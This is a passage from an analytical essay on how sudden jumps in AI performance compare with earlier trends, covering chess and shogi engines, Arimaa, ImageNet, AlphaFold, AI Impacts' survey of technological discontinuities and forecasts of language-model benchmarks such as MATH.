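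The average could understate how much Rybka 3 gained from the new machine, because some older programs could not use four cores. Grace collected rules of thumb by which doubling the speed was worth 60 points, each doubling of cores 40, and the 64-bit system about 30. With two doublings of cores, the hardware gain adds up to 170 points, which leaves only about 130 for software. The lists with fixed hardware support the higher figure.

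As with AlphaGo, the trend needs to be corrected for hardware. Between 2001 and 2007, while the test machine stayed the same, the top rating rose by 38 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 180 points would take almost five years of software progress, but it took one. That still leaves a discontinuity of about four years, so new hardware doesn't explain it away.

The best chess program's rating on the Swedish list then barely changed, reaching 3,241 in 2013, three points above its 2008 level. Extending the line from 1985 to 2007 gives 3,237 for 2013, so by then the rating was back near the earlier trend. Anyone who had refitted the curve in 2009 and expected faster progress would have been wrong. AlphaGo, by contrast, gained another 2,000 points in the two years after its jump.

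Rating lists can also jump without a change in playing strength. All the top programs on CEGT lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the 2011 programs were still available and were unlikely to have got worse. Grace thought the rating method had changed. The 2008 jump is credible because it appears on three lists. Nobody could make the same check for Go while CGOS was down.

### Deep Blue against the curve

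Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. That score corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, but six games are far too few to show that the machine was the stronger player. If it was only his equal, at about 2,850, it was still more than 400 points better than the best PC program on the Swedish list that year, which was rated 2,418. At 50 points a year, that is a lead of between eight and nine years. PC programs took nine years to pass Kasparov's record.

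This makes Deep Blue the chess event most like AlphaGo. A large company built special hardware and overtook people writing programs for ordinary machines, and the date could not have been predicted from those programs' rating curve. But Deep Blue, unlike AlphaGo, had a public line of rated predecessors. Grace reprints a chart that includes ChipTest, Deep Thought and other special machines up to Deep Blue, and she judged chess progress to have been smooth from the 1960s until about 2008. A forecaster who plotted the best machine of any kind, not just PCs, would have had a usable trend.

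*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have played at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1997 PC and at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. By this estimate, PCs were fast enough to match Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, but nobody had written software that good. A rating curve can't show how much better existing hardware could play with better software.

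The reverse experiment gives a similar answer. hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. On its original hardware, Rebel had been 1,215 rating points behind Stockfish on a modern PC. The faster machine closed 274 points of that gap, or 23%. Between two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, better hardware explained 30% to 50% of the gain. Old programs gain less from each successive doubling of speed, so software accounts for more of the improvement over longer periods.

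Much of the progress in chess came from new ideas, and the curve was still smooth, so progress in software is not jumpy by nature. It looks smooth when many people make small improvements and test them in public.

### An evaluation function borrowed from shogi

Until 2020 Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed chess program, scored positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. The formula's replacement came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi program YaneuraOu, explains on its website in *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) that shogi programmers had borrowed ideas from Stockfish for about five years, and that its search worked well in their game. They could not borrow its evaluation function, so they developed their own.

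The result was NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". It is a small network with few layers that takes in the positions of the pieces and outputs a score. A move changes only a few of the inputs, so the program updates the first layer's previous result instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

The shogi developer nodchip put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019 to show that it could be done. The first version was weak. In spring 2020, Raphexon estimated in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE* that its rating after a single round of training was a little over 3,100, hundreds of points below Stockfish itself. On 19 June, Isozaki wrote that it had not yet passed the original. On 6 August, Stockfish's developers added it to the main program. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported that the new evaluation was 92.8 points stronger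 than the old one in 60,000 fast games on equal hardware, and 89.5 points stronger in 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads.

This case tests recombination as clearly as any in games. Both parts were mature and public, and joining them made the best program in the world stronger within weeks. But the jump of 90 points equalled only a little over a year of earlier progress. Stockfish 11, released at the start of 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten two years earlier, a gain of about 75 points a year. The self-play bias affects Stockfish too. In the project's own tests, hippke found version 13 to be 631 points above version 3, but on CCRL the gap was only 379. The jump and the earlier rate both come from self-play tests, however, so the bias largely cancels when they are compared. On the Swedish list, the top rating rose by only 44 points in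 2020, less than in an average year.

The network replaced an evaluation function that already worked very well, while AlphaGo's value network provided the good evaluation function that Go programs had lacked for decades. That is probably why the first combination gave a year's progress and AlphaGo's gave several.

Most of NNUE's benefit came later. *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow* records that the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network when the developers removed it in August 2023. Even so, Stockfish's overall progress hasn't been unusual. The forum post *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* gives CCRL ratings of 3,148 for a version from 2011 and 3,644 for one from 2025, an average gain of 35 points a year. In 2026, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18.

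In YaneuraOu's *3 technologies in shogi AI that could be used for chess AI*, Isozaki recalls predicting a year earlier that NNUE would probably make Stockfish 100 to 200 points stronger. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the forecast to June 2019, fourteen months before the merger, and gives the figure as about 100. The first result fell just short of his range and the gap later grew beyond it. This was a very good forecast for a method nobody had yet made work in chess, though he didn't say when the gain would come. He relied on his knowledge of how well the networks worked in shogi rather than on the chess curve, which contained no information about them.

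*Evolution of a Chess Fish* reports that Stockfish's developers had heard of NNUE a year before they tried it, but assumed it was not worth the effort because it came from shogi. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a busy field can contain neglected ideas, although this one was worth only about a year of progress.

### Shogi programs

Programmers began working on shogi in 1974 and held a championship almost every year from 1990. The leading programs were weak at first and improved rapidly from about 2005 (Takizawa, 2019, *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)*). Kunihito Hoki's Bonanza, which won the championship in 2006, learned its evaluation function from recorded games instead of using values set by hand, and others soon copied the method. Bonanza lost to the champion Watanabe Akira in 2007. Programs beat active professionals in public matches in 2013, and in 2017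 Ponanza beat the holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. By 2019 the best programs were above top professional level (Takizawa, 2019, *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)*).

That rise was quick, but it took about a decade and had visible stages. Its pace is hard to pin down more exactly because championship results show which program won, not how much stronger it was than the previous year's winner. Seven different programs won the eight championships from 2012 to 2019, so leads were short.

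DeepMind then did in shogi what it had done in Go. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero beat Elmo, the 2017 champion, in 91% of games. That is a lead of about 400 Elo points. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest, which is a lead of only about 50 points, or one year of progress at the usual rate.

AlphaZero's learning method produced a large jump in shogi and almost none in chess. Some of the difference is due to draws. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together even when one hardly ever loses, while draws are rare in shogi. Stockfish may also have been closer to the limit of what a program could achieve. In both games, AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips and its opponents ran on ordinary processors, so its lead was not due to method alone.

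AlphaZero's lead in shogi didn't last long. By mid-2020 a free program called Kristallweizen, which used a search based on Stockfish's, was about as strong as AlphaZero, judging by the two programs' results against Elmo. Kristallweizen had already come second in the 2019 championship. If shogi programmers needed about two years to catch up, AlphaZero's jump was equivalent to about two years of their progress.

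### Arimaa

Omar Syed invented the game Arimaa in 2002 to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers. Two players move pieces from a chess set, up to four steps a turn, so an average position has about 17,000 legal moves, compared with 250 in Go. In 2003 Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human players before 2020 (Syed 2015). Each year the best program, running on ordinary desktop hardware, played three people, and it always lost until 2015.

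In 2015 Sharp, a program by David Wu, beat the three defenders with seven wins and two losses. Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, gives its ratings on the game's website, at two minutes a move:

| Year | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1,513 | 2,035 | 1,980 | 2,117 | 2,172 | 2,487 |

Sharp gained 315 points in the last year. It gained about 400 in fast games against its own older version, so self-play again gave the larger figure. How many years ahead of the trend this jump was depends heavily on where the trend starts. Sharp gained 64 points a year from 2011, when it first won the computer championship, to 2014, which puts the jump about four years ahead. Starting the trend in 2010 makes it eight years, and starting in 2008 makes it two.

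Wu tested nearly every change in hundreds of games or more, so he could say how many points several of them added. A set of routines that picked out urgent moves added 80 points. Teaching the program to place its pieces near the enemy pieces they could beat added almost 80 more. A penalty for crowding strong pieces together added 35, and a better way of judging desperate attacks added 15. These four changes account for about 210 points, roughly half of the gain in self-play, and the rest came from faster code and many minor refinements. The gain built up over a year of such changes, though it looked like a leap from outside. The two largest changes, at about 80 points each, were among the biggest single improvements he had seen in several years.

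The parts also depended on one another. Strong chess programs spend less time on moves late in their candidate lists, since those are usually bad. Wu had had little success with this in Arimaa, because Sharp could not sort thousands of moves well enough. In 2011 he had trained a model on expert games that put the expert's move in the top 1% of its list about 80% of the time. But it needed a tenth of a second per position, so Sharp could use it only for the position on the board and not for the positions it searched. The new routines did a similar job fast enough to use in the search, which made the chess technique useful. Yudkowsky's argument about missing parts describes this well, except that the part missing for four years added 80 points, not 1,000.

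Wu knew about the 400 points before the match, but he still called the result "both exciting and unexpected" and thought some luck was necessary. According to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile David Wu AB 11*, he entered the competition feeling confident but never expected to win so decisively. Syed's 2020 deadline can't count as a successful forecast because it was the end date of a prize, not a prediction.

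Very few people had worked on Arimaa before Wu. The Go programmer David Fotland (2015) recalls that his program, Bomb, won the first five computer competitions but lost to the human defenders every time. Wu notes that Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005, yet it still won every championship up to 2008.

### Did the jumps come where investment was low?

The table lists these cases alongside Go. Most have no budgets to compare, so the last column describes the earlier effort in words.

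| Game and event | Length of series | Jump in years | Forecast beforehand | Earlier investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue, 1997 | 13 years of PC ratings | 8 to 9 ahead of PCs | the trend for special machines, but not for PCs | high for special machines, modest for PCs |
| Chess, Rybka 3, 2008 | 24 years | about 4 | none from the trend | decades of competing programs |
| Chess, Stockfish's network, 2020 | 36 years | about 1 | 100 to 200 points, with no date | very high, by volunteers |
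| Shogi, AlphaZero, 2017 | no continuous ratings | about 2, from the time rivals took to catch up | none known | dozens of small teams |
| Arimaa, Sharp, 2015 | 7 years, one program | 2 to 8 | none, only a prize deadline | a few individuals |
| Go, AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 18 years of handicap games | about 6 | many, mostly too late | individuals and university groups |

Christiano's view predicts larger jumps where people had invested less, and the jumps in the table tend to fit. The smallest was in the most heavily developed program, while only a handful of people had worked on the Go and Arimaa programs. Rybka 3 fits less well. A small team built it, but commercial chess programs had competed for decades, and it still made four years' worth of software progress in one release.

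Deep Blue and AlphaGo suggest a slightly different rule. In both cases, the important factor was how much more a newcomer spent than everyone whose programs made up the curve. Six cases, with investment estimated informally, are not enough to settle the question.

They would still have been of some use in September 2015, when all but the shogi result and Stockfish's network were public. In 31 years, chess had produced two jumps equal to four or more years of progress, counting Deep Blue's lead over PC programs as one. That is about a 6% chance a year. Arimaa had just produced what may have been another such jump. A forecaster who expected a program to beat a top Go professional at some point in a central range of 2016 to 2023 had good reason to give a few per cent probability to it happening almost at once.

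## Image recognition and protein structure

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers used it to hold a yearly contest for programs that label images. Each team trained its program on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The program then made five guesses for each new image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by the 2015 winners He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), gives the rate for that year.

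| Year | Winning team | Error rate | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 3.1 | 47% |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. With extra training images, its error rate was 15.3%. The table omits this result because its entries up to 2014 used only the contest's own data.

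### The size of AlexNet's step

The error rate fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was a discontinuity of about three years.

Percentage points are a poor scale for this, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A logarithmic scale treats equal proportional cuts as equal:

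size in years = ln(25.8/16.4) / ln(28.2/25.8) − 1 = 0.453/0.089 − 1 ≈ 4.1

A third measure is the number of images a program labels per mistake. It rose from 3.5 to 3.9 between 2010 and 2011, then to 6.1 with AlexNet, which makes the discontinuity almost six years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same three answers, rounded to three, four and six years.

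AI Impacts therefore concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. However, no program could have met that threshold on the percentage-point scale. At 2.4 points a year, the error rate would have fallen from its 2011 level to zero in 10.75 years, so even a perfect score in 2012 would have been less than ten years ahead of the trend.

### What two earlier results can support

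The trend before AlexNet is a single year's improvement. AlexNet would have been nearly seven years ahead of trend if the underlying rate of progress was 1.2 points a year, but only one year ahead if it was 4.8 points. The two earlier results can't rule out either rate, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

The organisers also changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable anyway, because the number of categories and images stayed the same. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports that their network had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 contest's images, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner. Using this two-year improvement instead, with the same earlier rate of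 progress, gives a discontinuity of 2.7 years in percentage points or 3.7 on the logarithmic scale, so the new categories explain little of the jump.

AlexNet looks more exceptional beside the other 2012 entries. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without AlexNet, the best result would have improved by only two points in two years. At that rate, closing the gap between the runner-up and AlexNet would have taken almost ten years. Nobody could have calculated this before the contest, but it shows how little the older methods were still improving.

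The Tokyo group's own error rate fell much more steeply, from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012. That is about nine points a year, nearly as much as AlexNet improved on the previous winner. A team that is behind can gain this much by adopting or refining methods that others have already shown to work. AlexNet's gain was unusual because it was an improvement of that size over the best previous result.

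### The longer PASCAL record

Before ImageNet, the main contest for recognising objects was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, which began in 2004 according to Grace. It used 20 categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and chairs, and scored programs by average precision, which rewards them for ranking images that contain the object above those that don't. From 2009 to 2012 every entry also had to label the 2009 test images, so results from those four years are directly comparable.

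On the PASCAL benchmark, the best programs gradually got better at deciding whether an image contained an object. The top score in all 20 categories was higher in 2012 than in 2009, though some scores fell in between. Programs improved less steadily at finding where the object was, and in 2011 that progress was slow and some scores fell. The results showed no sign of an approaching jump, and a forecaster using them would have predicted several more years of modest gains.

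The two contests' scores can't be converted into each other, but their images were fairly similar. In ImageNet's own analysis of the 2012 contest, its images had about as many objects and as much clutter as PASCAL's. The big difference was the amount of training data. PASCAL had about 11,500 labelled images for training and validation in 2012, roughly a hundredth of ImageNet's number. A large neural network needs many examples, so PASCAL's training images alone were a poor test of what one could do, and its longer and better record gave no warning of the jump. Researchers later trained networks on ImageNet, adapted them to PASCAL and improved on the older methods there too.

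Grace noticed that some vision tasks had "recently seen faster progress", while gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking in many other areas of machine learning. But she was writing more than a year after AlexNet, so this was not a forecast.

### An old method on new hardware

In a 2013 email that Grace reprints, Yann LeCun, who had helped develop convolutional networks, wrote that the "entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned" by AlexNet. He attributed the result to an established method, very efficient code for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying improvements. This is a clear case of recombination, though LeCun was not neutral about a method he called his own.

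By his account, the team could train a model in about a week on one machine. AlexNet came from a small university team using hardware that many other groups could have bought, whereas Deep Blue and AlphaGo each came from a large company that spent far more than its rivals. The jump still fits Christiano's view that jumps come where people have invested little, since only 21 teams had entered the contest in its first three years combined.

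There had been one reason to expect more from neural networks than the contest's two earlier winners suggested. In the summer of 2012, a few months before the contest, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford reported 15.8% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories. They described this as a 70% relative improvement over the previous best, which implies an earlier accuracy of about 9%. The result did not show by how much a network would win on the standard 1,000 categories.

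In 2013, a year after AlexNet, most entrants used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The number of teams grew to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

### A change of slope

The winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut the error rate by more than AlexNet's 36% in 2012. The rate fell by an average of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011, so 2012 was both a jump and the start of a steeper trend.

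A forecaster standing at the end of 2012 could have extended the curve in several ways:

| Rate of improvement assumed | Forecast error rate for 2015 |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011, ignoring AlexNet | 18% |
| average of 2010 to 2012 | 7% |
| AlexNet's year alone | 4% |
| actual result | 3.6% |

The first forecast starts from the 2011 result, and the others start from AlexNet's. The boldest forecast was the most accurate. In chess, by contrast, the 2008 gain had not led to faster progress. This difference was perhaps visible at the time, because AlexNet was the first entry of a new kind and had obvious room for improvement. Microsoft's winning 2015 networks had up to 152 layers, 19 times as many as AlexNet.

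The same methods then produced a second jump in a related task. In ImageNet's detection contest, a program has to find every object from 200 categories and mark where it is. The winner's average precision rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The organisers had added training images between the two contests, and the 2014 winner also used images from the classification contest. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each kind of extra data helped by comparing versions of the same programs trained with and without it. Each added between one and four points, so together they account for at most about eight of the 21 points. The rest came mainly from better methods. There had been only one earlier detection contest, too few to show a trend, but the classification results of the two previous years gave good reason to expect a large improvement.

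### Protein structure and the GDT score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers publish the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or will soon find, but have not released. Teams submit their predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured shapes. CASP is a more reliable record than most benchmarks because nobody can tune a program to the answers.

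The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. It lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. The usual version averages the percentages that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 40% of a chain is within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is 70. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, has treated a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

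Programs predict a protein's shape much better when they can copy from a related protein whose shape is already known. The best test is therefore the hardest group of proteins, for which there is no useful known shape to copy. The scores below are the best team's median on that group.

| Contest | Best median GDT on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | roughly 30 to 45, with no clear rise |
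| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 | about 59 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

Each contest uses different proteins, often only a few dozen in this group, so a change of several points may only reflect an easier or harder set. The rises in 2018 and 2020 are too large to explain that way.

### What the results before 2018 allowed one to expect

GDT scores gave almost no warning of the first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in the CASP competition in 2018. Scores had been flat for a decade, so the earlier yearly rate of improvement was close to zero. Expressing the jump in years of earlier progress means dividing by that rate, which can make the discontinuity arbitrarily large.

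Another measure, the accuracy with which programs predicted contacts between amino acids, had already begun to rise. Two amino acids that are far apart on the chain may touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation changes one of them, a matching change in the other can keep the protein working. A program can therefore compare the sequences of many related proteins, find pairs of positions that tend to change together, and infer that they touch. Researchers had tried this since the 1990s, but they often mistook indirect links for contacts, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together. Around 2010 several groups developed statistical methods that separated the direct links from the indirect ones.

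CASP scored these contact predictions separately. About 27% of the best team's top-ranked contacts were correct in 2014, about 47% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. By 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago was predicting contacts with residual networks, the design He and colleagues had used to win ImageNet in 2015.

The first AlphaFold used the same methods. It took in patterns from related sequences, passed them through a very deep residual network, and adjusted the protein chain until it fitted the network's output. Its main refinement, which Xu was also working on, was to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids instead of only whether they touched.

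The next two teams in 2018 also used deep learning to predict contacts or distances, and they scored about 52 on the hardest proteins, so about two-thirds of the rise from 40 to 59 would have happened without DeepMind. A forecaster who followed contact predictions after 2016 could reasonably have expected a clear improvement in 2018, but would have had to guess to some extent how contact accuracy would translate into a GDT score. Move prediction had been a similar but weaker early sign in Go.

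### From AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2

The forecast for 2020 depended on which earlier results counted as the trend. If scores rose as much from 2018 to 2020 as they had from 2016 to 2018, the 2020 score would be 78. If they rose at the average rate since 2006, taking the 2006 score as about 40, it would be only 62. AlphaFold 2 scored 87, which was about one year ahead of the faster trend and about 16 years ahead of the slower one.

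The size of the jump here also depends on the scale. The distance to a perfect score fell from 60 points in 2016 to 41 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. If we plot that distance on a logarithmic scale and extend only the trend from 2016 to 2018, AlphaFold 2 was four years ahead of the trend instead of one.

At least one specialist, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard Medical School, made a dated forecast after the 2018 contest. He wrote that AlphaFold had made about twice the progress he would have expected from one contest. If the new trend continued, he thought, programs might predict the general shape of most proteins within two more contests, by 2022, with an average GDT of about 85. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92 over all proteins in 2020, two years earlier than he forecast. His forecast was still much better than most forecasts about Go, and he made it by treating the recent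 rise as a new trend. Few people seem to have published dated forecasts before the 2018 contest, when the record was still flat.

AlphaFold 2 relied less on combining existing methods than its predecessor did. It still used related sequences, but DeepMind had replaced most of the earlier system with a new network that predicted atom positions directly. The 2018 results showed that a well-funded team had entered the field, taken the lead at its first attempt and still had plenty of room to improve, but no outsider could have found the new design in them.

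Other researchers quickly closed much of the gap. In the summer of 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group built it before DeepMind released its code, working from what DeepMind had presented after the contest.

### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

Go, chess, image recognition and protein structure are only four cases, and people mostly discuss them because something dramatic happened. AI Impacts tried to find out how common jumps are in technology generally. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people they knew, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according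 to Discover magazine. They looked for data on each suggestion and left out many for which they found none. About fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

The search found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead. Ten of these events were robust discontinuities of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship Great Eastern, in the size of ships
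- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of messages
- the Paris Gun of 1918, in altitude
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of spans
- the first nuclear weapons, in explosive power by weight
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a ceramic material of 1987, in the temperature at which materials superconduct

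The other 53 events were smaller or less robust. Only five of them were robust, with leads of between ten and a hundred years.

The size of some of the largest jumps also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve fitted to that growth.

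The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had enough range. By then they were several times as fast as ships. Crossing times alone gave no warning of the jump, though someone who also plotted the range of aeroplanes might have predicted it. Neural networks likewise improved at other tasks before they affected Go ratings.

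### Why the sample overstates the rate

AI Impacts found at least one robust discontinuity, equal to over a century of progress at the earlier rate, in 12 of its 38 trends (32%). This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because people suggested these trends on the suspicion that they contained jumps.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest half of those 20, plus 20 of the other 980 by mistake. A third of the 30 suggested trends then contain a large jump, compared with 2% of all the trends. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The true share could exceed even that bound, since the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

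The kind of measure also made a large difference. The sixteen trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two discontinuities in total, neither as large as a century of progress. A Go rating or an error rate fits better in the second group, so the overall average probably overstates the chance of a very large jump in such a record, though six trends are too few to show by how much.

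The investigation provides the least evidence about jumps of the sizes that matter most for AI. It counted only jumps of ten years or more, and the discontinuities in Go, chess and image recognition were mostly smaller than that. Only two of its 38 trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, were about AI. Its results show that very large jumps occur, which is a reason to give them some probability even when a curve looks smooth. But forecasters can't use the results to estimate how likely a benchmark is to advance by five years' worth of progress in the next twelve months.

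The curves are more useful once a jump has happened. Of the 20 trends with a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 14 had one that coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Image recognition after 2012 and protein prediction after 2018 followed the same pattern, and in both fields the people who kept using the old rate made the worst forecasts.

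## Language-model benchmarks: forecasts against results

Since 2021, people have recorded forecasts about language models before the results came in, often as probabilities and sometimes for money. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored from 0% to 100%, so anyone can check the forecasts against the scores.

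### Why steady progress can look sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise, because they were flat.

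Rylan Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. Here are five invented models, each ten points more accurate per step than the last:

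| Accuracy per step | Problems solved | Expected right answers in a test of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 1 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 6 |
| 85% | 19.7% | 20 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 60 |

The first ten-point gain adds one point to the benchmark score, and the last adds 40. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the sudden rise became gradual.

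That helps a forecaster only if someone publishes the gradual measure in advance. People may also care about the all-or-nothing result, since one false step invalidates a proof. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a similar point to Yudkowsky, that progress may look gradual afterwards, when people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual on the measures they cared about. The essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

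Later research found that some scores are predictable. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes successfully predicting GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score over many hard tasks, but 18 points for single tasks, which is large enough to hide most of the disputed jumps.

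Scores on other benchmarks can also help with forecasting. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few common factors explained most of the differences in their scores. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against those factors.

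### Forecasts for the MATH benchmark

MATH is a set of competition problems for which a model must write its own answers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created it, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. The forecasters had expected programs to pass 50% only by 2025, about three years later.

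The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. They predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They came closer on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately altered images.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

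Trend extrapolation could not have done better, because MATH was new and almost nobody had tried it. A forecast of no change would have missed by 43 points, compared with 38 for the forecasters. One reader later suggested that the forecasters should have looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had moved. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That was a good reason to allow for a large jump, though a single example can't show how often such jumps happen.

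Google's Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, combined existing methods. Google further trained a very large language model on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due, so the forecasters would have looked much better if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each might add. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he rated his forecasts about equal to those of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU poorly, though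 their MATH forecast was good.

Steinhardt admitted that he had forgotten one important source of improvement, that larger models usually also get more training data. Even so, forecasts that started from the new level and listed the likely causes of further gains did much better than the first year's.

By the start of 2025, the best MATH score was 94.8%. The final Metaculus forecast was 95%, on a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The close match is weak evidence of foresight, because forecasters could revise their predictions until the day the answer was due.

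### Experts, superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

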